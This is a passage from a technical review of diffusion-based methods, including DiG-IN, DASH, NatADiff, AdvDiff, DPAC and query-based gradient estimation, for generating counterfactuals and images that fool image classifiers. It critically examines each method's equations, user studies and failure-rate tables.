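DiG-IN can also start from a photograph and produce a visual counterfactual, a similar image that the classifier assigns to a chosen class. A captioning model first describes the photograph, for example as "an image of a dog at the beach". DiG-IN finds noise and step-by-step values of ∅ that reproduce the photograph from this caption. It then replaces "dog" with "cat" and reuses the network's original attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the picture, to preserve the layout. Finally, it takes 20 gradient steps to maximise

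log p_f(y | x) − d,

where d measures how much the background has changed from the original photograph x̂:

d = w₁ ‖(1 − S′) ⊙ (z₀ − E(x̂))‖² + w₂ ‖(1 − S) ⊙ (x − x̂)‖².

The mask S is about 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and S′ is a smaller copy for the latent. E(x̂) is the photograph's latent, ⊙ multiplies position by position, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. Since 1 − S is zero on the object, the object can change colour and shape freely, while every change to the background adds to the penalty. A penalty on the whole image would have to be stricter for small objects than for large ones. DiG-IN makes the mask by using the attention maps to find where the object's name had the most influence, picking five points there and passing them to a segmentation model.

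This discourages changes to the background but doesn't rule them out, partly because the autoencoder that converts between pixels and latents can alter regions that should stay the same. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) copies the original pixels back outside the edited region as a last step.

### The user study

Augustin and colleagues compared their counterfactuals with those of *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (DVCE), an earlier method that adds the classifier's gradient during sampling. They drew 30 examples at random from more than 3,000 and showed 30 volunteers both versions of each, side by side in random order.

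| Judgement | DiG-IN | DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| The image is realistic | 76.0% | 40.4% |
| It shows meaningful features of the target class | 81.3% | 63.7% |
| It changes mainly the object | 89.1% | 73.8% |
| It is the better of the two | 59.5% | 18.1% |

In the remaining 22.5 percent of comparisons, participants rated the two equal. The gap in realism is too large to be chance. Even if everyone had given the same answers, leaving only 30 independent judgements, the gap would be about three standard errors. DVCE's low score fits its own earlier study, in which 20 people rated 34.7 percent of its images realistic.

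The study left out examples in which either method failed to bring the classifier's confidence to 0.8, so it compares only successful results. It also doesn't isolate the benefit of optimising through the whole process, because DVCE uses an older diffusion model at 256 by 256 pixels, while DiG-IN uses Stable Diffusion at 512 by 512. Some of DiG-IN's advantage may come from its better generator.

Another difference is where the features of the new class come from. DVCE's generator receives no class name, so the classifier has to supply these features. An ordinary classifier's gradient produces nearly invisible changes, so DVCE uses the gradient of a second, adversarially trained classifier and adjusts it to lie within 30 degrees of the first one's. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the two gradients while generating 100 counterfactuals and found them more than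 60 degrees apart in 97.73 percent of cases. DVCE's images therefore partly reflect what the second classifier has learned.

DiG-IN needs no second classifier here, but its prompt names the target class, so Stable Diffusion can draw a convincing cat regardless of what the classifier has learned about cats. A realistic feature in the result is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on it. The optimisation does affect the image, though. In one example, swapping "Walker hound" for "redbone" in the prompt left the classifier's confidence at 0.00, and the gradient steps raised it to 0.99. Different classifiers also led to visibly different images.

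Counterfactuals for misclassified photographs avoid much of this problem. The caption already names the correct class, so the change has to come from the optimisation rather than from swapping the class name. For viaducts that CLIP had labelled as steel arch bridges, the optimisation changed the shape of the arches, which suggests that CLIP separates the two classes by shape rather than material.

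### Where the search fails

DiG-IN is limited by what its generator can draw. When the target was a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, the edited prompt produced a human, because Stable Diffusion doesn't associate the word with a dog. The optimisation restored the background but could not produce the breed. *Direct Trajectory Optimization* has the same problem with a video game character that its generator represents poorly. As with small generators, the search does not reveal a classifier's weakness on something the generator cannot draw.

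Some failures come from the editing steps. An inaccurate mask protects the wrong part of the picture. Swapping the class name can also change the layout so much that 20 gradient steps do not restore it. Starting from one photograph of an ice bear, DiG-IN recovered the layout when the target was a brown bear but not when it was an American black bear.

The search can miss problematic cases that the diffusion model can generate, although Augustin and colleagues write that their method can find any of them. It makes a few small moves from a single starting image, and they acknowledge that the problem has many local optima. Like gradient ascent in the example with two failure regions, it can find one weakness without showing that another exists.

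### One learned prompt for many images

DiG-IN optimises each image separately, so one result may be an isolated accident. Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, optimise a prompt that has to work for many images. They add 5 or 10 invented words to the prompt, as in textual inversion, and adjust the words' vectors by gradient steps through Stable Diffusion to raise

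the average of L(f(x), y) over labels y and over images x generated for y.

Because the average covers many starting images and noise samples, a high value means the prompt describes a systematic failure. The search uses only five denoising steps, which the researchers found more stable.

The average loss also rises if the images no longer show y. To prevent this, Yeo and colleagues keep the animal's original pixels and let the generator redraw only the surroundings. On wildlife camera photographs, the search still raised the loss by adding an elephant next to a giraffe. The researchers therefore switched to a loss that rewards uncertainty spread evenly over all classes, which a second recognisable animal does not produce. They can also start from a noisy version of the original photograph instead of pure noise. For depth estimation, a separate task, they stop the search once the loss reaches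 a set threshold.

A valid image can still be very different from any the classifier will be used on. Yeo and colleagues use CLIP to limit this mismatch. They average the CLIP vectors of either text descriptions of the target domain or about a hundred unlabelled photographs of it. They then add a loss term that penalises prompts and images whose CLIP vectors are far from that average.

They tested this on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset whose training images show waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. Without the CLIP term, the search found strangely styled images that fooled the classifier but were no more useful as training data than images generated from the prompt "nature". Adding the term tended to produce waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the combinations missing from the training set.

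The wildlife experiments test whether the images are specific to one classifier. The table shows accuracy at new camera locations after further training on generated images.

| Source of the added images | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| Prompts optimised against the ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 72.6% |
| Prompts optimised against the transformer | 83.9% | 77.2% |

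Yeo and colleagues conclude that the optimised prompts produce data tailored to a model. The transformer's results support this, but the ResNet-50 gained as much from the transformer's images as from its own. Some of the gain must come from the CLIP term, which used unlabelled photographs from the test locations.

The choice of which vectors to optimise affects validity. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) changes the vector of the class word, such as "hamster" in "A high-quality image of a hamster". Changing that vector is riskier than adding new words, because it makes the generator draw a hamster.

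### Could a written prompt have found these failures?

Augustin and colleagues justify using the gradient by arguing that some failures are "unknown unknowns". Existing datasets rarely contain them, and in their view no text can describe them, so a tester cannot prompt for them. But a few words can describe each of the paper's own CLIP examples, and the researchers used such descriptions to search LAION-5B. A script that prompted for parts of each compound class name would soon have tried "waffle" and "arch bridge".

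A weaker argument, that some failures are hard to guess but easy to describe once found, is more plausible. Augustin and colleagues' work on single neurons gives it some support. Several neurons of one classifier respond to different kinds of water. Images generated from the prompt "water" activated them only weakly, while optimised images activated them more strongly than any training photograph. But "water" is a general word, and a more specific description might have done much better.

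The same three researchers later ran a more direct test. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, look for images on which a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, reports an object that isn't there. For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might cause this mistake. One version of the method used the descriptions to search ReLAION-5B, a cleaned-up edition of LAION-5B. The other turned each description into an image, optimised it and searched with the result. Its loss was

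−log p("Yes" | x) − log(1 − p_det(object | x)),

where p("Yes" | x) is the model's probability of saying that it sees the object and p_det is an object detector's confidence that the object is present. The detector has the role that g has in DiG-IN.

Across three vision-language models, the optimised queries led to 1.6 to 2.2 times as many real images that caused the mistake, and 1.3 to 2.1 times as many groups of similar images. Few people would guess some of these groups. The description "a rock's cracks and fissures" turned into a picture of beads, and a model then reported leopards in real photographs of beads. For "bathtub", the search moved from scented lotions on a shelf to bath bombs. People checked 3,800 of the retrieved images and found that 5.2 percent did contain the object and 7.8 percent were ambiguous, so most of the failures are genuine.

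This supports the weaker argument, although the two versions compared differ in more than the optimisation. One searches with text and the other with an image, and the DASH researchers note that a text query can miss suitable photographs even when it describes the right idea. The optimised version also uses far more computation. DASH uses a generator that needs only one denoising step instead of many, but each query still takes about 50 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. All 19,000 queries for one model would take about 11 days.

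The written descriptions also used no feedback from the model under test. In *UNBOX* (2026), a language model rewrites a prompt of up to 20 words to raise a classifier's score for a chosen class. It receives the loss after each attempt and moves to a different scene if the loss has not improved for three steps. A search of this kind with the same computing budget would be a stronger baseline for the gradient method than 50 fixed descriptions.

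One can also restrict the optimisation to real words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) feeds a set of adjustable vectors to BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, and uses the completed sentence as the prompt for Stable Diffusion. The Gumbel-softmax technique makes the choice of word differentiable, so the gradient can pass from the classifier through the generator and BERT to the vectors. The gradient is very weak by the time it reaches them, so the method stores the word that has worked best so far in each blank and trains BERT's output toward it.

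DEXTER generates images that strongly activate a class, not images that the classifier gets wrong, but its user study gives some evidence of what written prompts miss. One hundred people compared heatmaps of the regions that the classifier attends to with images from DEXTER and from an earlier method that uses unrestricted prompt vectors. They more often matched DEXTER's images to the heatmaps by meaning and context, and the earlier method's images by shape, texture and colour. The gradient may therefore have its clearest advantage over written prompts in visual details that have no common name.

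## Adding the classifier's gradient at each denoising step

DiG-IN generates an image, sends the classifier's gradient back through all the denoising steps, adjusts the inputs and starts again. Guidance, which takes less computation, generates the image once and nudges it toward the classifier's mistake at each denoising step. Developers first used it to make diffusion models draw a requested class. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) timed a plain version at 13.5 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. With an ordinary classifier, however, the nudges tend to add up to a hidden perturbation, which most later work on guidance tries to prevent.

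### The guided score

A noisy image at step t has the form x_t = α_t x₀ + β_t × noise, where x₀ is the clean image. If p(x_t) is the density of such images, the gradient of log p(x_t) points toward more probable ones. Statisticians call this gradient the score, which has nothing to do with a classifier's scores for its labels. A diffusion model's noise prediction ε supplies it directly:

∇ log p(x_t) = −ε(x_t, t) / β_t.

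Now suppose a tester wants images to which the classifier gives a particular wrong label w. By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | w) = p(x_t) p(w | x_t) / p(w). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(w) drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the image:

∇ log p(x_t | w) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(w | x_t).

The image should still show the true class y, so the first term becomes the diffusion model's score for a prompt that names y. A factor s sets the strength of the second:

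guided score = ∇ log p(x_t | y) + s ∇ log p(w | x_t).

This has the same two parts as the one-dimensional example, where −z pulled back toward ordinary latents and a constant 3 pulled toward failure. The finished images are meant to follow a tilted distribution, which is p(x | y) multiplied by the s-th power of the classifier's probability for w.

The formula assumes that y and w are independent once x_t is known. This holds for a finished image, because the classifier's answer depends only on the image, but it fails early in denoising. If a noisy image could still become either a tiger or a roll of toilet paper, the classifier will mostly answer "toilet paper" in the cases where no tiger appears, yet the formula adds the two terms as if they didn't conflict. Collins and colleagues point out that strengthened guidance also no longer matches the noising of any real set of images. The sampler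 is therefore not guaranteed to reach the tilted distribution.

### Showing a noisy image to an ordinary classifier

The first guided diffusion models used a special classifier that had learned to recognise images at every noise level. A tester has to work with the classifier under test, which has usually seen only clean images. The usual solution is to estimate the clean image from the noisy one by rearranging the noise equation:

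x̂₀ = (x_t − β_t ε) / α_t.

The classifier labels x̂₀, and the gradient runs back through one pass of the denoising network to x_t. With Stable Diffusion, it also passes through the decoder. (If the classifier is closed, one has to estimate this gradient from its answers.)

The estimate is poor when the noise is high. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.8, an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise shifts the estimate by 0.13. At α = 0.1, the same error shifts it by about 1, which is half the full range of brightness if pixels run from −1 to 1.

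Even with a perfect noise prediction, the estimated clean image x̂₀ is only the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t. If half of these show a tiger facing left and half show a tiger facing right, x̂₀ is a blur that resembles neither, and the classifier's output for the blur is not the average of its outputs for the clean images. Collins and colleagues therefore add the classifier's gradient only after the first 30 percent of the noise schedule.

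### AdvDiff and the hidden perturbation

*AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2024) introduced this kind of steering. It adds the raw gradient of the classifier under test to ordinary class guidance and adjusts the starting noise toward the wrong label. Collins and colleagues re-implemented the step-by-step guidance with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a ResNet-50. When they chose the wrong label at random, the classifier failed on 99.6 percent of the images.

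We can learn little from that number about which kinds of image the classifier tends to get wrong. In the example that Collins and colleagues show, the images with and without guidance look almost the same, and differ by a faint pattern like that of an ordinary pixel attack. For the general problem, they cite *GradCheck* (2024), by Vaeth and colleagues, and *Understanding and improving training-free loss-based diffusion guidance* (2024), by Shen and colleagues. When a classifier without robust training guides a diffusion model, the result is usually a coherent image that doesn't show the requested class, although the classifier assigns it to that class. A program that searches for classifier failures records such an image as a success, even though the guidance failed to produce a picture of the requested class.

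Collins and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this. Images that fool a classifier exist very close to almost every natural image. The diffusion model's score resists large departures from natural images but hardly resists tiny ones, while the classifier's gradient points to the nearest region with the wrong label. Combining the two therefore tends to produce a natural image with an invisible change.

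Two further tests in the same paper support this. The first averaged the ResNet-50's probabilities over cropped, rotated and grey copies of each image, which disrupts a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. This reduced the classifier's failure rate from 99.6 to 35.2 percent. The second test used DiffPure, a defence that adds a little noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and any faint pattern. This reduced the failure rate to 35.0 percent.

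Guidance probably contributed little to the remaining 35 percent. Eight other classifiers, whose gradients were not used, failed on 26 to 35 percent of the same images. Dünkel and colleagues found a similar failure rate for a ResNet-50 on unsteered Stable Diffusion images. The raw gradient therefore seems to have produced almost no failures that depend on visible content.

*DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) used guidance to explain classifiers that sort scanned business documents into types such as letters, memos and scientific articles. In preliminary experiments, direct guidance produced hidden perturbations in these scans, as it can in photographs.

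The gradient does contain some visible information. Collins and colleagues mapped it for three real photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. In a photograph of a school bus that the model labelled "snowplow", the gradient was concentrated on the bus and the snowbanks beside the road. In one of a snail labelled "cockroach", it was concentrated on the snail and its shadow. Three chosen examples are weak evidence, but they illustrate the information that the remedies are meant to preserve.

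### Averaging and filtering the gradient

One remedy is to average the classifier's outputs over several transformed copies of x̂₀ and take the gradient of that average. A pattern tuned to exact pixel positions helps on only some copies, so its contribution partly cancels, while a large visible feature survives a crop or rotation. DiG-IN averages over random crops for the same reason. NatADiff, the method of Collins and colleagues, also rescales the averaged gradient to a length of one, so s alone sets the size of the push.

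Averaging makes hidden perturbations harder to find but does not rule them out. Some faint patterns change the classifier's output on every copy, and the averaged gradient leads toward them.

Another remedy is to keep the classifier's gradient only where it roughly aligns with the diffusion model's own direction for the class. That direction is the difference between the model's noise predictions with and without the class as conditioning. Saifullah and colleagues use a filter from *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* that computes the angle between the two at each position of the latent and sets the gradient to zero wherever the angle exceeds 45 degrees.

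The threshold is less strict than it sounds. Their latent has three numbers per position, and in three dimensions a random direction can easily fall within 45 degrees of a given one. A meaningless gradient would therefore still pass the threshold at about 15 percent of positions.

With the filter, guidance changed a ConvNeXt's prediction to the chosen document type for 98.6 percent of 10,000 test documents, and a ResNet-50's for 84.5 percent. It also changed more of each page than necessary. To turn a letter into a memo, it rewrote the title, the header and the signature. Saifullah and colleagues then restored the original page patch by patch, as long as the classifier's new prediction stayed the same and its confidence dropped only a little. In the letter, only the change to the header remained. This second stage cut the average pixel difference for the ConvNeXt by three quarters and lowered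 its mean confidence from 99.8 to 93.5 percent.

The filter suits explanations better than failure searches. An explanation of what would make a letter look like a memo should use features of real memos, which the diffusion model has learned. A failure search needs an image that is still a letter, but the filter pushes toward real memos, which the classifier would correctly label as memos. The filter also tends to discard cues that the classifier has learned and the diffusion model has not, such as a scanner mark that happens to be common on memos in the classifier's training data.

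### Guiding toward a mixture of two classes

NatADiff starts from the observation that real photographs which fool classifiers often contain something associated with the wrong class. Besides the prompt for the true class, it uses a second prompt that joins the two names, such as "toilet paper and tiger". Let v_y be the change in the noise prediction caused by the true-class prompt, and v_mix the change caused by the joint prompt. The prediction becomes

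ε(x_t) + 7.5 × [(1 − μ) v_y + μ v_mix],

to which the sampler adds the averaged classifier gradient. At the usual setting of μ = 0.2, the joint prompt gets a fifth of the weight.

For part of the schedule, the sampler also takes each step five times, adding noise back each time so that the diffusion model can repair damage from the guidance. If the classifier does not give the finished image the wrong label, NatADiff tries again with stronger guidance, up to five attempts in all. Generating an image takes about 103 seconds, nearly eight times as long as with plain guidance.

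Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per setting. They chose the wrong class either at random or by taking the class whose name is most similar to the true class's name according to CLIP. The table gives failure rates in percent when the gradient comes from a ResNet-50. The averages over the other eight classifiers are calculated here from their figures.

| Method and wrong class | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 after DiffPure | Eight other classifiers |
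|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance, random | 99.6 | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| Plain guidance, similar | 99.9 | 42.4 | 38.9 |
| NatADiff, random | 96.9 | 56.3 | 51.8 |
| NatADiff, similar | 99.3 | 71.3 | 64.3 |

NatADiff's failures transfer much better to other classifiers. Adversarial training gave little protection, and the two classifiers that had it still failed 55 to 67 percent of the time. But these rates include mistakes the classifiers would have made without any steering. Plain guidance is a convenient control because it uses the same generator and seems to add few visible changes. NatADiff raised the failure rate on other classifiers by 20 to 25 percentage points compared with plain guidance.

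The DiffPure column suggests that NatADiff's images still contain hidden perturbations. Purification lowered NatADiff's success rate on the ResNet-50 by 41 points for random wrong classes and by 28 points for similar ones. The average over all nine classifiers, which Collins and colleagues emphasise, fell by only 5 to 8 points, but eight of the nine had not guided the search, so the images had no perturbations tuned to them for purification to remove. When the classifier averaged over crops and rotations, it still failed on 85.7 and 96.6 percent of images. This is weaker evidence against hidden perturbations, because NatADiff's own gradient comes from averaging over similar transformations.

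Collins and colleagues ran ablations, removing one component at a time, to show where the improvement comes from. All rows use random wrong classes and the ResNet-50's gradient.

| Version | Eight other classifiers | FID to ImageNet photographs | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | 31.4% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| NatADiff without transformed copies | 42.4% | 56.7 | 81.7 |
| NatADiff without the joint prompt (μ = 0) | 46.7% | 67.7 | 78.9 |
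| NatADiff (μ = 0.2) | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff with a strong joint prompt (μ = 0.5) | 65.9% | 61.7 | 80.1 |

The joint prompt, the paper's main idea, adds only five points at the recommended setting, while the transformed copies add nine. Timing may explain part of the remaining gain. In the re-implementation, plain guidance acted only during the last 20 percent of the noise schedule, while NatADiff's acted during the last 70 percent. A diffusion model has settled the layout and the objects by the late steps, so guidance applied only then can change little except fine detail. Testing plain guidance on the longer schedule would have made the comparison clearer.

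### Are the images closer to natural errors?

Collins and colleagues conclude from the FID to the hard photographs of ImageNet-A that their images resemble natural errors more than those from plain guidance do. With random wrong classes and the ResNet-50, the FID fell from 92.4 to 77.3. But with similar wrong classes, which gave the best transfer from the ResNet-50, it rose from 92.7 to 95.9.

Even the fall is hard to interpret. Three of the methods compared alter real photographs instead of generating images from noise. The unaltered photographs had an FID of 94.7 to ImageNet-A, and two of the three methods lowered this to 76.8 and 77.9, about the same as NatADiff. Collins and colleagues attribute these low values to the photographs that the methods started from, but the FID of those photographs was higher before they were altered. More likely, altering an image in almost any way can move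 it toward ImageNet-A in the feature space. The same alterations moved the photographs away from ordinary ImageNet images, raising that FID from 58.0 to about 65, and NatADiff's images with random wrong classes were further from ordinary photographs than those from plain guidance.

### Does a mixed image still have one correct label?

A tiger whose fur has a papery texture is still a tiger, so "toilet paper" is an error. If the picture shows a tiger beside a roll of toilet paper, both labels are defensible, but ImageNet allows only one label per image, so a reasonable answer counts as an error. If the tiger has disappeared, the classifier is right and the prompt no longer describes the image. Collins and colleagues found images of the last two kinds when they raised μ, and the value at which they appeared varied between pairs of classes. They chose 0.2 because they saw no such images at that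 setting when they looked through the results.

They then asked 22 people about 60 images from 148 classes that are easy to recognise. The participants reported the true class in 91 percent of cases, the wrong class in 7 percent and neither in 2 percent, so most of the images are valid. But the answers add up to 100 percent, which suggests that participants could not answer "both". That answer would be the most useful one for judging a method that mixes two classes.

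The automated measures cannot settle this, because invalid images score well on them, especially on transfer. As μ rose from 0 to 0.5, the failure rate on other classifiers rose from 46.7 to 65.9 percent, and the FID to ImageNet photographs improved. Damaged images can also transfer well. When a large vision transformer, ViT-H, supplied the gradient and the wrong class was chosen at random, the other classifiers failed on 70 percent of the images, the best transfer in the study. However, the FID to ImageNet photographs was 88.0, and Collins and colleagues say visible artefacts inflated the success rate.

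The joint prompt also limits what a tester can learn. A school bus in the snow fools a classifier because of its surroundings, but a tester using the matching joint prompt, "snowplow and school bus", would be requesting an actual snowplow. Wiles and colleagues instead tested captions that mention the surroundings, such as a flower under a fly, and leave the correct label clear.

### Removing the part of the gradient along the score

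Strong guidance has another problem, which is that image quality collapses. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, trace this to the part of the classifier's gradient that is parallel to the diffusion model's score. Movement along the score, forward or backward, changes how probable the noisy image is. Movement at right angles to it does not, at least for small steps. DPAC therefore subtracts the parallel part. If g is the classifier's gradient and s is now the score, it uses

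u = g − (g·s / s·s) s.

For example, if s = (−2, 0) and g = (3, 4), then u = (0, 4). The method then rescales u to length one and moves the latent a fixed distance η along it after each of the last denoising steps.

For a small step δ, log p(x + δu) equals log p(x) plus δ u·s plus terms of order δ². Since u·s is zero, the log density of each noisy image stays the same to first order. That is what DPAC preserves, and it is less than the "distribution-preserving" in its full name, Distribution-Preserving Adversarial Control. To preserve the whole distribution, as much probability must flow into every region as flows out, which means ∇·(pu) = 0. This expression expands to

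∇·(pu) = p (u·s + ∇·u).

DPAC makes the first term zero and leaves the second. In two dimensions with a standard normal distribution, the score points toward the centre, so DPAC allows only movement around the centre. All the latents could move around to the same side. Each would keep its distance from the centre, and therefore its density, but their distribution would be very different from the standard normal.

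Lee and colleagues describe their projection as a substitute that takes less computation than an exact one, which would satisfy the full condition. But the exact projection could not produce extra failures, because guidance that leaves the distribution of images unchanged also leaves the share of failures unchanged. DPAC can therefore raise the failure rate only because its substitute is inexact. Their equations lead to the same conclusion. The ideal control is the projection of the gradient of the expected final loss onto the flows with ∇·(pu) = 0. Every gradient is orthogonal, on average over p, to every such flow, so the projection is zero.

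The paper's other theoretical result is an upper bound on distortion. The KL divergence between guided and unguided sampling paths equals half the average squared size of the push, added up over time, and the divergence between the finished images cannot be larger. To extend the bound to FID, Lee and colleagues assume that the image density satisfies a concentration condition (Talagrand's inequality) and that the feature network stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. They acknowledge that the equality for the paths does not apply to the practical method, which moves the latent by fixed distances after each step.

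They tested DPAC with a latent diffusion model on the first 100 ImageNet classes, generating 1,300 images per setting. The wrong class was always the next one in ImageNet's list, usually a related animal. The baseline was their re-implementation of AdvDiff, which adds the classifier's gradient in the same way but keeps all of it.

| Step size η | AdvDiff: success | AdvDiff: FID | DPAC: success | DPAC: FID |
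|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.35 | 50.1% | 35.74 |
| 1 | 100% | 34.98 | 97.9% | 34.58 |
| 2 | 100% | 34.66 | 100% | 33.90 |
| 5 | 100% | 39.90 | 99.9% | 35.09 |
| 10 | 100% | 69.37 | 99.6% | 44.89 |

DPAC avoids most of the collapse at the largest step size, but a tester has no reason to use a step that large, because the whole gradient already succeeds 97 percent of the time at 0.5. At about equal success rates, AdvDiff has an FID of 35.35 and DPAC, with twice the step size, has 34.58. The difference is small for an estimate from 1,300 images, although using the same random noise for both methods makes the comparison more precise. In practice, DPAC mainly makes the choice of step size less critical.

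Lee and colleagues also report that DPAC uses 66 percent less "energy" than AdvDiff at every step size. They measure this energy before DPAC rescales the gradient to a length of one. Removing part of a vector always shortens it, and the rescaling then restores the length, so the figure doesn't show that DPAC changes the images less.

DPAC doesn't prevent hidden perturbations. A faint pattern can be at right angles to the score, and the projection then leaves it unchanged. Such a pattern also barely affects the FID, so a method that produced only hidden perturbations would do very well in a table like this one. DPAC could be combined with averaging over transformed copies, since averaging changes how the method computes the gradient and DPAC changes which part of it the sampler uses.

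### Related methods

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys 18 diffusion-based attacks on image classifiers. It places AdvDiff and NatADiff in a group that adds an adversarial term during denoising, separate from methods that convert a photograph into a latent and then optimise the latent. The group also includes ScoreAdv and a method by Jiang and colleagues based on Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. According to the survey, Jiang's method works in two stages to separate conflicting preferences, presumably for natural appearance and for fooling the classifier.

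*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses nearly the same update as AdvDiff and adds two components. After each complete image, it shifts the starting noise along the classifier's gradient and generates again, three times in all. It can also use a reference photograph. A saliency map marks the regions that matter most for the photograph's correct label, and at every step the sampler blends a noisy copy of those regions into the image. This should help validity, since the recognisable part of the object comes from a real photograph.

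When a ResNet-50 supplied the gradient, ScoreAdv succeeded on 97.6 percent of images and AdvDiff on 92.1 percent. On nine other classifiers, the average failure rate was 51.2 percent for ScoreAdv and 49.7 percent for AdvDiff. That gap widened to between five and seven points when classifiers other than the ResNet-50 supplied the gradient. Huang and Tang report an FID of 44.9 for ScoreAdv, the lowest of the eight methods they compared on image quality, but they did not include AdvDiff in that comparison.

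## Estimating the gradient from the classifier's answers

DiG-IN, NatADiff and DPAC compute their gradients from the classifier's weights, so their results can't show how much of the benefit comes from following a gradient and how much from having the weights. Chen and colleagues separate the two with a method that follows a gradient through an open diffusion model but estimates it from the probabilities that a closed classifier returns. Zhao and colleagues' early latent search also used only the classifier's answers, but it sampled at random instead of following a gradient.

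### From random changes to a gradient

The search raises a score S, the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the runner-up, the most probable class other than the correct one. To estimate the gradient of S at a latent x, the search draws q random directions u₁ … u_q from a standard normal distribution. It moves the latent a short distance η along each of them, asks the classifier for its probabilities, and computes

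ĝ = the average over k of [S(x + ηu_k) − S(x)] / η × u_k.

If g is the true gradient and η is small, the fraction is close to g·u_k, the slope of S along u_k. The estimate therefore shifts toward directions in which S rises and away from those in which it falls. The coordinates of u are independent and have variance 1, so (g·u)u averages to g over many draws.

For example, suppose a latent has two numbers and the true gradient, which the tester doesn't know, is (2, −1). The runner-up has a probability of 5.0 percent, so S is −3.00. The tester tries two directions with η = 0.1.

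| Direction u | S after the move | Slope | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −2.90 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | −3.30 | −3 | (3, −3) |

The average of the last column is (2, −1), which is exactly right because the two directions happen to be at right angles and of equal length. If the second direction had been (0.5, 1.5), its slope would have been −0.5 and the estimate would have been (0.375, 0.125), with the wrong sign on the second number. Chen and colleagues use only the signs of the estimate and move every number in the latent by the same amount. With a move of 0.05, the bad estimate would still raise S, but by 0.05 instead of the 0.15 that the correct signs would give.

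The obvious alternative is to change one number at a time, which takes at least one query per number in the latent. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which uses random directions against text-recognition software, notes that the number of queries per step does not depend on the number of dimensions. With a fixed number of directions, however, the estimate gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Stable Diffusion's latent has 3,136 numbers. With 30 random directions, the estimate is typically about 84 degrees from the true gradient, and only about 53 percent of its signs are correct. A short calculation suggests that a signed step then raises S about a tenth as much as a step with every sign correct.

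Even poor gradient estimates can be useful. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took true pixel gradients, kept a random 20 percent of the signs and randomised the rest, so that about 60 percent were correct. A single step along these signs fooled an ImageNet classifier on more than 60 percent of images. They also proved that estimating the gradient from random directions is close to optimal when queries are few and nothing is known about the gradient beforehand.

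The method needs probabilities because, if the classifier returned only a label, nearly every difference in the formula would be zero. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, worked around this by measuring how often a label stays the same when random noise is added to the image. Their attack then took a median of 2.7 million queries per image, compared with 11,550 when they could see the probabilities.

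### Queries between denoising steps

Chen and colleagues turn a photograph into a partly noisy latent by running the last 5 of 20 DDIM steps backwards, then denoise it with a prompt that names the correct class. The search changes the latent in six stages, one before the five denoising steps and one after each of them. Each stage uses up to 60 or 120 queries, for a maximum of 360 or 720 per image. No number in the latent can change by more than 0.1 within a stage, but the limit resets at the next stage. A stage ends early if the classifier gets the image wrong.

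To save time, the decoder turns the current latent directly into an image for each query, without running the remaining denoising steps. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that spends all its queries on the first noisy latent and completes the denoising for each one, much as DiG-IN optimises its inputs through the whole process. With 360 queries and the same limit of 0.1, this version lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy to 34.5 percent, while the alternating version lowered it to 21.8 percent in about a sixth of the time.

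The difference in accuracy is mostly due to the limit, which applies once in one version and six times in the other. With a limit of 0.15, the version that completes the denoising reached 20.9 percent accuracy at an FID of 58.9, and the alternating version reached 21.6 percent at 59.8. The alternating version's main advantage is therefore speed, as it takes about 10 seconds per image instead of 47.

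### Results on eleven classifiers

The test set contains 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The eleven classifiers are five convolutional networks, four transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. Chen and colleagues ran the search separately against each classifier and compared the results with transfer attacks, which take their gradient from another network, called the substitute, and make no queries to the classifier under test.

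One of them is DiffAttack, from *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), which optimises the latent of a photograph while keeping the diffusion model's attention maps close to the originals. The strongest is a version of APA, from *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025). APA first fine-tunes a small set of extra weights so that the generator keeps reproducing the photograph when its latent changes, then follows the substitute's gradient. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe APA in their survey as based on Direct Preference Optimization, but Jiang and colleagues write that this technique is unsuitable here because stable pairs of better and worse attack images are too hard to collect.

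| Images | Queries per image | Average accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | none | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack, substitute's gradient | none | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| APA, substitute's gradient | none | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Estimated gradient | up to 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Estimated gradient | up to 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |

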